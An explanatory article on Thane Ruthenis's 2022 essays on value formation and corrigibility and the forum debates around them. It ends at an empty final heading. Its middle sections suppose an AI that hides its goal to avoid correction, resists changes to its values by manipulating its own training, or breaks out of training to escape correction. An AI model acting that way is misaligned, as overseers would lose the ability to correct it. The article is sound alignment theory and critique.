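# Thane Ruthenis's November 2022 posts on value formation and corrigibility

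## The two posts and the ideas they build on

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of its theory first appeared as essays on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where writers argue about how minds more capable than any existing AI might work inside. Thane Ruthenis, one of those writers, published two such essays in November 2022. *Value Formation: An Overarching Model* appeared on 15 November, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror site of LessWrong. *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* followed on 24 November. GreaterWrong lists the first as a 34-minute read and the second as a nine-minute read. Both are pure theory, with no experiment and no working program. Ruthenis later published *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* in January 2023 and *Current AIs Provide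 Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that December (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The view stated in the December title partly explains why the 2022 posts rely on theory alone.

*Value Formation* asks where an agent's values come from. People who look inward find a jumble of urges and preferences, and some manage to compress it into principles. Ruthenis wants to know what procedure does this, what keeps it from collapsing when a person's picture of the world changes, and whether an AI would go through something similar. The post considers an AI produced by a greedy selection process, meaning training or evolution seen as a long series of small changes, each kept because it immediately improves performance. Such a process first produces heuristics, learned rules that recommend actions based on part of the agent's picture of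 the world. Ruthenis proposes that the agent later merges the aims implicit in these rules into a few abstract goals, a step the post calls value compilation. Ruthenis hoped a sufficiently detailed account would show developers where they could intervene, and which training methods or architectures would make the outcome better or worse.

The worry behind this is inner misalignment, in which a trained agent pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The usual example is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. Stone Age humans had no concept of a gene, so they could only evolve desires for things that tended to go along with spreading genes. An AI could likewise score well in training while pursuing something that merely accompanies a high score.

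Corrigibility, the subject of the second post, is an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers, including correction of its goals. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist correction, because a successor with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a later formal treatment, splits corrigibility into deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth and having little impact on the surroundings, and ranks all of these strictly above the task.

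Ruthenis starts from a less formal source, a passage in the essay *The Hard Problem of Corrigibility*. It describes an agent that behaves as if it regarded itself as incomplete, suspected errors in its own design and welcomed an outside force trying to fix them. In *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference*, Ruthenis treats the passage as a literal design specification and asks whether one could build an AI that distrusts its own reasoning, including its reasoning about whether to obey, until humans have approved it.

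The two posts are more similar than their titles suggest. *Value Formation* ends by tentatively proposing to train an AI until it can plan in a general way, delete the values it has picked up, and connect its planning machinery directly to its concept of human values or of corrigibility, "probably corrigibility". The later design leaves the planner in place and adds hand-written machinery around it. Both designs require engineers to find a planner inside a trained network. Ruthenis took the argument for expecting one from John Wentworth, another writer on the same forums.

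### General-purpose search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 15 August 2022) begins with the example of an acquaintance called Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Most of these jobs came up only once, but Benito still did them decently. Humans therefore seem able to solve problems without having practised each one. Wentworth calls part of this ability general-purpose search. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition excludes gathering information and carrying out the plan.

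People planning a trip to the grocery store can make the problem easier by setting aside most of the constraints and starting with the one that is hardest to satisfy. If their calendar is full and there are plenty of shops, it makes sense to find a free hour first and then choose a shop that is on the way. Similarly, in a maze, ignoring the walls makes straight-line distance to the exit a rough guide to which passage to try. Many of Wentworth's readers had instead pictured search as generating complete plans and rejecting the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow for anything complicated.

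Such guides, which Wentworth calls heuristics, steer a search, whereas Ruthenis's heuristics recommend actions directly. Wentworth's heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person does well to choose a time first whether they are planning a grocery trip, a holiday or a visit to the cinema. A planner can therefore reuse the same heuristics for very different goals.

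Wentworth gives two reasons why training would put such a planner into a neural network. The first, taken from the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is compactness. When tasks are varied, one general planner needs fewer of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than a separate routine for every task. The remaining parameters can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement the planner, and training is more likely to land on one of them. The second reason is recursion. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle breaks down into shorter routes, say by way of Sacramento, and the same procedure can find each of them if it accepts a new destination each time. Useful search therefore favours a retargetable planner, one that works on whatever goal it receives.

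Ruthenis gave a further reason in the comments. Agents in the real world often face new situations, for which they cannot have memorised an answer. Where failure is fatal, selection directly favours generality. Wentworth agreed that the post was missing this point and called it important.

The compactness argument is the weakest of these. Ivan Vendrov replied in the same comment thread that standard training methods favour parameters of small magnitude, which need not mean a short program. Vendrov argued that if large models contained much smaller solutions, engineers should be able to shrink them ten- or a hundredfold, but knew of reductions of only about a factor of two before performance dropped badly. Lucius Bushnaq thought that the two kinds of simplicity, small parameters and short programs, might be nearly equivalent, but had only a partial derivation.

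Vendrov also thought the recursion argument applied only to networks that loop, which the transformer, the dominant architecture, does not do within a single pass. Ruthenis notes in *Value Formation* that a language model can get around this limit by chaining passes together, which lets it think indefinitely. Despite these objections, Vendrov came to consider search-like algorithms in trained networks more likely than before.

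It is harder to say whether the planner would form a separate part. Wentworth gave a "relatively high chance" to a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective. But a network could plan well with its planning spread across many specialised circuits, and most of the reasons above would still hold. Of those reasons, recursion comes closest to favouring a module. *Value Formation* requires a planner that the rest of the agent can call on. *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* requires more, since engineers have to locate the planner and write code around it. Ruthenis says there that the proposal assumes Wentworth's post is basically correct.

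### Natural abstractions

A planner also needs concepts in which its problems can be stated. In Ruthenis's model, these come from the world-model, the agent's internal picture of its environment, represented as a graph of causes and effects. The graph has one node for "an atom" and another for "a spider", even if the environment consists only of atoms. Ruthenis relies on a second idea of Wentworth's for some assurance that an AI's nodes would match concepts a human could recognise.

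*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) presents the hypothesis as two claims, one about the world and one about minds. The first is that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. For example, a spider contains an enormous number of atoms, but somebody across the room can predict nearly everything of interest from its position, its size and whether it is moving. The concepts people ordinarily use are summaries of this kind. The second claim is that very different kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will settle on roughly the same summaries. Wentworth adds in a set of slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that science could not work the way it does unless something like the first claim held fairly often. This is a reasonable argument for the claim about the world, but it gives less support to the claim about minds because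 the scientists were all human.

*Value Formation* relies heavily on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Ruthenis supposes that each heuristic centres on one natural abstraction or a sensible cluster of them, as a chess heuristic centres on the state of the board. If so, a short description can capture what each heuristic does, and the agent can work out what its heuristics are for. The surgical plan at the end of the post also depends on the hypothesis, because a planner can be connected to the AI's concept of corrigibility only if the AI has one that matches the human concept.

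Work on the question continues, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of alignment research. The results it lists include a theory by Wentworth and David Lorell of summaries that stay stable across different minds' concepts. It also lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that different neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Similarity among networks is encouraging for Ruthenis's purposes, though "human values" is a much harder test than "spider" because the concept is so intricate.

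Even complete success would not settle what a mind values, because two minds can share the concept of a human and want entirely different things to happen to humans.

### Shards and wrapper-minds

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how wants form. Its main authors, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, developed it with Charles Foster and Logan Smith in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts that began in July 2022. A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives an everyday example. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers the joke-teller's reward system. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After enough repetitions, the person has a "friendship-shard",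 which pushes them to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby and may have little effect otherwise.

On this view a person's values are a collection of such influences. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, by David Udell, extends the account to any system that learns by reinforcement, so it yields predictions about AI as well as psychology. Introducing an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI would resemble a ruthless, coherent optimiser or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theorists expect something closer to the mishmash.

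The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had argued against the picture of the ruthless optimiser in June 2022, on different grounds. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* identifies a set of assumptions common in writing about alignment: that an advanced AI has a single final goal, that nothing inside the AI can ever change it, and that an outermost loop serving this goal decides when to use each of the AI's abilities. If such an AI played superb chess, its skill would come from the chess-playing routine, and the loop would only decide when to play. nostalgebraist saw no reason to expect the loop, since humans far outstripped other apes without one. Human goals also change over a lifetime, often with the person's approval. The familiar argument that an agent will protect its goal from interference applies only to an agent that already has a fixed goal, and doesn't explain how the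 agent came to have it.

In a follow-up on 17 June, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) named this design a "wrapper-mind", an agent whose whole intelligence serves one fixed goal. nostalgebraist describes the post as more poetic than argumentative, but does argue in it that a powerful optimiser pushes the world to whatever extreme its goal favours, and that an extreme that is ideal by one standard is usually terrible by any other, even a fairly similar one. Sharing most of a wrapper-mind's preferences would therefore be little protection. Human values, by contrast, grow with understanding. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty. A wrapper-mind would gain the thirty-year-old's powers but keep using them for the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

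Donald Hobson's reply in the comments shows a gap in this argument, since a goal can change for no good reason. Hobson imagined an AI that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on makes staples. This AI is not a wrapper-mind, but people would be no safer around it. nostalgebraist values people's ability to be moved by reflection and argument, and an AI without a fixed goal could still lack that ability.

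Pope, commenting on the same post, thought wrapper-minds would be hard to build, doubting that a system's values can easily be separated from its search for effective plans. In Pope's view, a system trained to pursue many goals competently really has many goals by default, and replacing them with one the engineer chooses is not trivial. Wentworth's retargetable planner is supposed to allow that replacement. Ruthenis borrows from both writers, placing a separable planner among many shard-like heuristics, so the model's two sources disagree about how easily a planner can be separated from values.

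Ruthenis agrees with nostalgebraist that greedy training would not normally install a fixed goal at the outset, but expects a capable agent to move towards one afterwards. A footnote to *Value Formation* calls shard theory "basically correct", and Ruthenis rejects only the alignment plan that the theory's supporters drew from it. Under that plan, developers would ensure that a young AI had at least one strong shard that valued humans, and would rely on that shard to keep its share of influence as the AI worked out what it wanted. Ruthenis fears that the AI might instead come to see its concern for humans as one instance of some more abstract value, and then trade humans away for a better instance.

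## How the model turns heuristics into values

*Value Formation* represents the agent's environment as a graph of causes and effects. Some nodes are the agent's observations, some are its actions, and some determine its reward. On each turn, the agent reads the observation nodes and sets the action nodes. The effects spread through the graph, and a fixed function computes a score from the reward nodes. The agent observes only a few nodes directly and infers the rest with its world-model.

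The set-up comes from Ruthenis's earlier post *Convergence Towards World-Models*, which explains why an agent would need a world-model. A rule that responds directly to observations may be enough when reward is one step away from an action, but when it is many steps away, other causes interfere at every step and the right action depends on all of them.

In this model, a heuristic is a function from part of the world-model to actions. General-purpose search is a function from the world-model and some target values to the actions that would bring the world-model closest to those targets. The following is a paraphrase of the post's formulas in simpler symbols:

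h(m) = a

search(M, x, g) = the action a for which M predicts the smallest distance between x and g

Here M is the whole world-model, m is the part of it that the heuristic responds to, a is an action or set of actions, x is a node and g is its target value. A heuristic for fleeing spiders responds to a nearby spider and always prompts the agent to flee. The search accepts any node and any target value, so it can produce a plan for avoiding spiders or for finding them.

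Ruthenis starts partway through training. The heuristics already do much better than chance, earning perhaps half of the possible reward. But the environment is too complicated for fixed rules, and training has just produced a general-purpose search.

In the comments on the post, the shard theorist Turner objected to the word "smallest" in the definition. Suppose someone wants to have ice cream in hand within three hours. A planner that minimised the distance to that target over every available plan might spend all the person's money on hiring friends to buy ice cream from different places. Turner thought that adding targets, such as keeping most of the money, would not fix the definition, because people don't have a complete description of the state they are aiming for. Turner expected the search to consist of useful tricks, such as checking recent memory for anything relevant, or thinking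 of five options and taking the best.

Ruthenis replied that a planner hardly ever compares complete plans, as in Wentworth's example of a grocery trip. Ruthenis added that the planning problem includes the effort of planning, so a planner handles trivial errands quickly from habit and thinks carefully about serious matters. Ruthenis conceded that the minimum in the formula was "somewhat misleading" and that the first version of the idea had worked without it. Turner still wanted the assumption flagged "extremely heavily".

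This reply makes the planner more believable, but the formula no longer defines it. Once effort counts, the search returns a plan that is good enough for the effort it takes, and the model includes no standard for how good that is. Most of the later steps require only a planner that reliably moves chosen nodes towards chosen values.

### Why training would not aim the search at reward

Ruthenis gives three reasons why a greedy selection process would not give a new planner the reward nodes as its target, even though that is the obvious use for it. Doing so would turn the agent into a wrapper-mind.

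The agent may have no concept of whatever determines its reward, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. In that case, the planner has no goal to plan toward.

Even with the right concept, the agent would lose knowledge stored only in its heuristics. Ruthenis gives the example of a person camping in an unfamiliar forest who hears crunching sounds at night and is suddenly on guard without knowing why. The reaction is useful, but the camper's world-model contains neither the rule ("be on guard when you hear this") nor its purpose. Ruthenis calls the rule procedural knowledge and the purpose implicit knowledge. A planner connected directly to reward would bypass both. The agent would immediately perform worse, so greedy selection would discard the change. Training might instead produce a planner that pursues reward and also tries to recover this knowledge, but Ruthenis thinks this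 would work only if the agent had unlimited time to think before acting.

The third reason is that turning the reward nodes into a usable goal may take a great many small changes, even when the world-model already represents those nodes. The planner contributes nothing until all the changes are in place, so the earlier ones don't improve performance and selection does not keep them.

*Convergence Towards World-Models* describes a similar obstacle among the heuristics themselves. A heuristic that has often been helpful gains weight, meaning priority in conflicts. If an early heuristic controls a good stand-in for reward, it may already capture most of the available score by the time the agent discovers reward itself. A later heuristic aimed at reward then adds too little to ever displace the earlier one.

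The first reason looks temporary, at least for an AI that learns from text, because people have written a lot about how AI systems receive reward. The second assumes that heuristics are hard to read, which Turner disputes. The third is harder to get around, but it is an intuition about what small changes can reach that Ruthenis does not derive.

### How heuristics steer the search

The planner needs an immediately usable target, and Ruthenis proposes that the heuristics supply it. By this stage the agent has two internal structures with a consistent format. One is the world-model, which forms because pooled information predicts better than scattered information. For example, a mouse is less likely to be present if there is a cat nearby. The other is a shared channel that carries the heuristics' activation strengths and settles conflicts between them. The heuristics' scales can differ, so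 if one's strength runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the second always wins. Connecting the planner to these two structures takes relatively few changes.

Heuristics can then influence the planner at several points. They can determine which problem it works on, as when a person in pain can think only about how to stop the pain. They can bias its planning, as when fear keeps someone from considering certain options. They can override the planner, as when someone staggers back from a threat before any plan is ready.

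A planner makes such an agent better at what it was already doing. For example, a heuristic for avoiding ambushes may have started with a crude routine for guessing where a predator could hide. The heuristic can now use the planner to improve on those guesses, with the old ones as a starting point.

### Working out what the heuristics are for

The planner still receives only hunches from the heuristics. Training could make the heuristics readable one at a time, but this would take very many steps. Ruthenis thinks it would be quicker to improve the planner's ability to reverse-engineer them. The planner would track when each heuristic activates, which others activate alongside or against it, and what happens when the agent acts on it. It could also run thought experiments by putting the world-model into a hypothetical state and observing which heuristics activate.

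This gives each heuristic a contextual goal, which Ruthenis represents as a node and a target value. The node usually comes earlier in the causal chain than reward. Suppose training strengthened a heuristic because keeping a certain node steady tended to raise reward. The heuristic deals only with that node, while many other causes also affect reward. Keeping the node steady is therefore the clearest pattern in the heuristic's behaviour, and the planner recovers this as its goal. Similarly, the goal of a chess heuristic is to win, whatever the player's reason for wanting to win.

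Inner misalignment arises at this point in the model because the planner builds the agent's goals out of stand-ins for reward. Further training may not remove it. Once the agent's overall goal agrees with reward in, say, 95% of cases, Ruthenis expects that making the agent more capable will usually raise its score more than correcting the goal would. A sufficiently capable agent might also hide its goal to protect it from correction.

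Knowing what a heuristic is for has practical advantages. A camper who realises that the night-time alarm guards against ambush can pitch the tent away from a noisy waterfall, teach the rule to a child who has never felt the alarm, and watch for strange smells as well as sounds. They can also ignore the crunching in a forest they know has no predators.

Turner doubted that heuristics would be as opaque as Ruthenis's account requires. Habits of drinking juice and drinking milk both involve grabbing a cup and presumably share the machinery for it, which should encourage common formats. An agent that learns to predict its future observations would also learn to predict its heuristics, for example that it will stop to stare at the doughnuts when it tries to leave the grocery store. The world-model can also use the heuristics directly when it simulates a situation. Turner also argued that the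 world-model isn't especially transparent, since people often find it hard to say why they think someone is angry with them.

Ruthenis accepted that heuristics would have consistently formatted inputs and outputs and would share some machinery, but thought their purposes would still be hidden. No part of a heuristic represents its goal, so the planner has to observe what the heuristic does. Imagining the dark forest may set off the alarm and even improve a prediction about being attacked, but the person doesn't learn what the alarm is for. Ruthenis attributed predictions that people can't explain to heuristics activated by imagination. Ruthenis defined the world-model proper as containing only what is consistently formatted and consciously accessible, and admitted that this definition was "kind of circular".

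If the world-model is defined as the readable part of the mind, the claim that heuristics are harder to read is circular and tells us nothing new. It is still plausible that a heuristic's purpose is harder to recover than its behaviour, and shared machinery does little to refute this. But if Turner is right that the planner can easily predict its heuristics, the planner can also use much of their knowledge. That would weaken the second reason against aiming the planner at reward, but it would also make contextual goals easier to recover.

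### Merging the goals

Ruthenis argues that once an agent has recovered a long list of contextual goals, its planner tries to replace them with fewer, more abstract ones. The agent could instead check which goals apply and settle the conflicts between them, but this is slow, and someone might attack the agent before it finishes. The contextual goals would also fail in surroundings that lack the familiar objects they refer to. The planner does this work while the agent is running, with no further help from training.

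The planner's main method is conjunction. Suppose two heuristics each control a node, and together they keep a third node, downstream of both, close to some value. The planner guesses that the heuristics were for controlling the third node and adopts that as the goal. The new goal is about as strong as the two heuristics combined, and the agent stops caring about the first two nodes for their own sake.

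In an invented example, one heuristic holds x at 10 and another holds y at 5. In the original environment z = x + y, so z stays at 15. Then the environment changes so that z = x + 2y. An agent with the old goals still holds x at 10 and y at 5, so z rises to 20. An agent that has compiled those goals into "keep z at 15" has to give up at least one of the original targets, by lowering x to 5, lowering y to 2.5, or changing both.

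Inferring a goal from these heuristics involves a lot of guesswork. In the original environment, the two heuristics also held x − y at 5, so their record fits a goal about the difference as well as it fits one about the sum. It fits the original pair of targets better than either. For example, if x drifted to 12 and y to 3, their sum z would still be 15, but both heuristics would activate. The planner's choice of goal depends partly on which of these quantities its world-model represents, and Ruthenis acknowledges that the same heuristics may be compatible with several final goals.

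Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and came to like expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he concludes that he really values high status. He still enjoys the cars and pillows but would now readily exchange them for yachts and champagne, a trade that would have made no sense to him as a child. Moral views can change in the same way. A woman who instinctively shrinks from murder may decide that her real objection is to people dying, and so become able to kill a serial killer to save others.

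Many goals have no common purpose. A person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma seem unrelated, so the planner keeps both and may find a connection later. When Turner asked what would happen to an agent that wanted diamonds and ice cream, Ruthenis answered that it would work out how much of one it would trade for the other and pursue a weighted sum of the two.

Trade-offs become harder when two goals require incompatible actions. The planner can then reuse the old method of settling conflicts, which is to minimize the sum of the activation strengths. Ruthenis could not find a compact general rule for this, since much depends on details such as whether the agent can partly achieve a goal. The weights are also questionable because they developed to settle which heuristic should act, and the heuristic that usually prevails is not necessarily the one whose goal matters most.

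Some goals conflict almost every time, such as a desire to smoke and a desire to stay healthy. If the desire for health is always stronger, it suppresses the other completely. But if the desire to smoke is itself a compiled value, the planner can decompile it into the goals it came from and combine those differently. For example, the smoker may have wanted to relax and to feel cool, and Ruthenis suggests "a fabulous fidget toy" instead.

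### Spiders, lost faith and habits of thought

The order in which the agent merges its goals can change the outcome. Ruthenis imagines a person with three equally strong inclinations: to look at spiders, to learn about their biology, and to flee when one is nearby. The person lives in a country with few spiders, spends their days on pictures and articles, and compiles the first two inclinations into "I like spiders". Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover the fear. They may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with a value they already hold. If they had met plenty of spiders from the start, they might have concluded only that spiders are "kind of neat" but frightening.

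Ruthenis suspects that this matters more for humans than for an AI whose parameters no longer change. When a human acts on a compiled value for long enough, it becomes a habit and takes the reinforcement that would have gone to the habits it came from, which may die out. A frozen network keeps its original heuristics, so it could undo a poor compilation and try again. It might end up with the same goal whatever order it started in, though that goal would still be only a proxy for reward.

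A change in the world-model can also leave a value without its object. Little happens if a person learns that something they care about has parts. Most people care whether a friend is happy, but not how the bacteria in the friend's gut are arranged. Losing a religious faith is more serious, because the thing the person valued turns out not to exist. Ruthenis's remedy is again to decompile the value. The former believer remembers why they came to care about God, perhaps from a wish for a higher purpose or a sense of belonging, and looks for something else that would satisfy that wish. Someone who stops believing in souls may more easily transfer their concern to minds. If the missing object was central to the person's picture of the world, the rebuilt values may be very different from the old ones.

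This remedy fits poorly with what Ruthenis says about human learning. Decompiling a value requires the goals it came from, and in a human those may have weakened once the value replaced them. Someone who has held a belief for forty years might have few of those goals left, whereas a frozen network would still have all its original heuristics.

Ruthenis considers the real problem to be heuristics that act on thinking itself. A spiritualist may refuse to accept any picture of the world without spirits, and a loyal person may reject any line of thought that ends in hating their friends. Ruthenis suggests that people who hold to fixed moral rules have stopped compiling their values at a certain point and accepted some inconsistency as a result. Such heuristics have an advantage because they can block the reflection that would replace them, whereas a liking for silk pillows can't stop reflection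 from turning it into a liking for status. Ruthenis counts even a knack for folding blankets as a proto-value, but expects it to have very little influence because it is weak and probably can't interfere with thinking.

The planner may also misread a heuristic or take a shortcut, as people sometimes do by adopting a ready-made answer from a religion, philosophy or ideology instead of working through their own inclinations. The values they end up with may have little to do with the heuristics they began with. To predict the final goal, an observer would have to know the initial heuristics, the structure of the environment, the data the agent met and the order of events. Ruthenis was unsure whether this is possible.

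## Whether learned agents converge on a single goal

Shard theory, as Filan introduces it, focuses on the similarities between AI training and how a person learns within a lifetime. *Value Formation* attributes to the theory an alignment plan based on the same comparison. According to this plan, an AI trained by gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts a network in small steps) will probably have many values, as people do, so developers don't have to build one that cares only about human values. They need to give it at least one strong shard that values humans and can influence how the AI thinks about its own values.

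Shard theorists compare planning to bidding. A shard that formed around drinking juice bids for plans that lead to juice, and a shard that values humans would bid against plans that harm them. The shard that values humans would also bid when the AI worked out what it wanted in general, so the result would still include some concern for humans. The AI might still cover much of the cosmos with paperclips, but it would also want to help people. This approach is attractive because a rough overlap between the AI's values and human values would be enough.

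Ruthenis's case against the plan has three premises: a capable agent is driven to compile its values, the compiled goal displaces the goals it came from, and care for humans is as vulnerable to displacement as any other value. The AI might decide that it likes humanity only as an instance of something more abstract, as the vain man decided about his silk pillows. People may be safe if that abstraction is "all possible sapient life", but the AI would trade them for paperclips if paperclips were a better instance of the abstraction. Ruthenis adds that even a well-chosen set of starting values may be compatible with several final goals, and that humanity would survive under only some of them.

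In a footnote, Ruthenis considers adding a shard that flatly forbids this trade. People similarly refuse to replace someone they love with a "better" person. Ruthenis is unsure whether the shard would work, but expects that developers with enough control over the AI's mind to add it could also align the AI perfectly. This conclusion is too quick, because one prohibition may be easier to instil than the whole of human values, although it would have to cover every way of abstracting humanity away.

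### Whether agents have to compile their values

Ruthenis argues that "at the limit of optimality" agents tend to become "wrapper-minds", which pursue a single goal, because an agent with many separate goals is slow, copes badly with unfamiliar surroundings and can be exploited. If different heuristics control its planner at different moments, the agent works against its own earlier and later plans, and someone could lead it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall. Ruthenis adds that training might directly give the planner the task of unifying the heuristics, because only their combination is a good stand-in for reward.

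Turner answered that sentence with "Strong disagree." Coherence theorems are mathematical results about the consistency an agent needs to avoid being exploited, and Turner did not think they imply a single goal pursued everywhere. Turner described utility as "more like a contextual yardstick" for trade-offs, such as how many diamonds to give up for some ice cream. Turner was also unconvinced that separate values would fail in new surroundings, since motives such as going home or making people happy should carry over well.

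Ruthenis accepted that an agent need not want unlimited amounts of anything. Its desire for ice cream might stop at 1,000 servings, but it would then try to maximise its chance of reaching 1,000, or the time it spent with that many. An agent that settled for a good-enough plan would be little safer, because a very powerful agent might come up with an extreme plan with almost no effort.

Turner is right that consistency doesn't require a single goal. An agent can value ice cream, diamonds and human welfare at fixed rates of exchange without being exploitable, and it doesn't need to replace them with something more abstract. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason for an agent to settle its trade-offs, but Ruthenis's argument needs more than that.

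An AI that has settled how to trade off its values may still leave humans with very little. Suppose it values both paperclips and human welfare, and a unit of resources buys three points of value as paperclips or two as welfare. If it maximises the total, it spends everything on paperclips, even though it also values welfare highly. It divides its resources only if further paperclips become worth less to it as it makes more, or if some limit or prohibition stops it from spending everything on them. The shard plan therefore depends on how the AI combines its values as well as on how strong they are.

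A commenter, Dalcy, asked why the agent's existing goals wouldn't lead it to resist compiling them. In Ruthenis's model, various parts of the agent can call on the planner. One call might have it pursue a goal recovered from a heuristic, and another might have it merge several such goals. While pursuing the first goal, the planner could foresee that the merger would displace that goal and try to prevent this by manipulating the agent's own training. Most of the other goals would give it the same reason to resist, so compilation would probably fail.

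Ruthenis replied that most calls to the planner are for short jobs. A planner looking for an escape from certain death does not also work against moral philosophy. Training might also establish the habit of compiling values before the agent could resist it. But Ruthenis agreed that the resistance Dalcy described happens in people. Some distrust abstract arguments for the greater good and remain deontologists, who hold to moral rules, instead of becoming utilitarians, who maximise welfare. How far a mind compiles its values depends on the strength of its drive to compile relative to its shards, and the process may freeze "at some arbitrary point".

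Ruthenis then wondered whether developers could deliberately set the balance so that compilation stops before it absorbs the AI's care for humans. The idea seemed "promising at first glance", though it is close to the protective shard discussed sceptically in the footnote. It also weakens the first premise considerably, because if compilation can stop early, the objection to the shard plan depends on where it stops.

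Dalcy also expected an AI with long training in good conduct to keep behaving well in familiar situations, whatever abstract goal it had compiled. Ruthenis disagreed, giving the example of someone raised to think it disrespectful to shake people awake. That person may conclude that the rule exists to keep people happy, and drop it after moving to a society where nobody minds. An AI might drop "keep humanity around" in the same way. The comparison holds only if the AI regards keeping humanity around as a means to something else. People can care about their friends for their own sake, rather than for some further purpose that different friends might serve better.

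### Whether care for humans has to be perfect

Turner did not see why heuristics would lose control to the search. If shards direct the planner, a shard that values humans has no reason to bid for a plan in which people die. Turner also did not see why such a shard would have to match human values perfectly, as *Value Formation* says it must. Ruthenis thinks this requirement removes most of the plan's advantage, but that any workable approach would share it.

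Ruthenis agreed that the shard would not bid for such a plan, but thought that in an advanced agent the shard would have less power than the planner's interpretation of the shard's goal. In Ruthenis's example, the shard cares about people but is hardly troubled when someone loses a thumb, while another shard enjoys the sight. A planner trying to satisfy both would decide that tearing off thumbs for fun is fine, even if the first shard is much stronger. Ruthenis admitted that the case is unrealistic but thought the planner would use any imperfection like this.

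Even a perfect shard might not be enough, because the planner could dismiss the shard's concern for humans as a false alarm, just as the camper ignores crunching sounds in a forest without predators.

The thumb case shows that omissions matter, but the harm is only as large as the omission. People lose their thumbs because the shard leaves thumbs out, but it still protects people in other ways. A more capable planner would find more omissions, so the danger grows with capability, but the shard doesn't have to be perfect from the start. The planner might also overrule the shard, which would be more serious. But the camper ignores the alarm because the alarm is meant to prevent an ambush and nothing could ambush them. The planner would need a comparable reason to ignore a shard meant to protect humans who are present and at risk.

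In the same exchange, Ruthenis gave up the idea that a collection of shards would want to compile itself, and argued instead that greedy training would build this compiling into any sufficiently advanced mind. Ruthenis argued that an agent aimed at reward could work out useful habits for itself and replace them when circumstances changed, and that, given some time, it would do at least as well as any fixed collection of shards.

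### The argument from diverse training

On 28 December 2022, six weeks after *Value Formation*, Ruthenis expanded this argument in a short post, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. Ruthenis accepts that habits are enough for many tasks and that shards are a real stage in an agent's development. The argument concerns training that moves the agent between many complicated environments, including some it has never seen. Any set of habits serves some stand-in for reward, and in some environment the stand-in will differ from the reward. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent explicitly aimed at reward would do well in every environment.

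Ruthenis then argues that such an agent would pursue nothing else. Training will sometimes leave it with few resources or a poor chance of success. Any effort spent on another goal then makes failure more likely, so training weakens other goals in proportion to how much they distract the agent, and strengthens its tendency to gather every useful resource. Ruthenis does not expect a perfect wrapper-mind, and accepts that the process may end halfway, as it does in humans.

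This seems to conflict with *Value Formation*, which gives three reasons why training would not aim a planner at reward. Ruthenis reconciled the two by treating value compilation as an indirect route to reward. The compiled goal is still only a stand-in for reward, but more diverse training should bring it closer.

One commenter replied that the post conflates how a mind is organised with what it pursues. Once an agent with some other goal understood what training rewarded, it could score as well as an agent that wanted reward, so selecting for high scores could not separate the two. More diverse training might teach the AI exactly what the reward is without making the AI care about it. An agent could also escape further correction by no longer trying new things or by breaking out of training.

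The same commenter thought the argument was close to a tautology. If training produced an agent with a different goal, Ruthenis could always answer that the training had not been diverse enough. If "diverse enough" means whatever produces an agent aimed at reward, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

In response, Ruthenis defined "diverse enough" without mentioning the outcome. An environment qualifies if the agent's memory cannot hold all the heuristics it needs, which forces it to invent new ones. Ruthenis thought that whatever invents them would have to rank above the existing heuristics, since it must be able to suppress those that no longer work. The commenter agreed that the agent needs such a mechanism, but not that it must rank above the heuristics. In the commenter's view, shards could use it as a temporary tool, for example to find a way back to familiar ground,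 and then carry on as before.

The new definition avoids the charge of tautology but makes it harder to conclude that learned agents converge on a single goal. An agent that can invent heuristics may use them to pursue one goal or many. Wentworth's retargetable planner also has this capacity, and it is useful because it accepts whatever goal it receives.

Another commenter argued that even if there is a setting of the network's parameters at which the agent pursues reward and training has nothing left to correct, a series of small updates would not necessarily lead there. A collection of shards that wins at chess and crosses the room whenever training requires it would also receive no further correction. The point about small updates resembles the third reason in *Value Formation*, where the planner contributes nothing until a long series of changes is complete.

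Ruthenis answered "Yes, absolutely" when asked whether the post describes one pressure among several. Ruthenis denied expecting an AI to seek reward signals for their own sake, and gave the example of an AI that was trained to find cheese in mazes but learned to pursue something that tended to accompany the cheese. Ruthenis expected that sufficiently diverse training would lead such an AI to pursue the cheese itself.

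That expectation is reasonable, but we can't tell whether a human-valuing shard would survive the pressure without knowing how strong it is. Ruthenis's description of people gives some reason to think it might. People can act like wrapper-minds for a time, for instance while trying to earn a first million dollars, but most let their aims drift and partly value doing so.

### The contest entry

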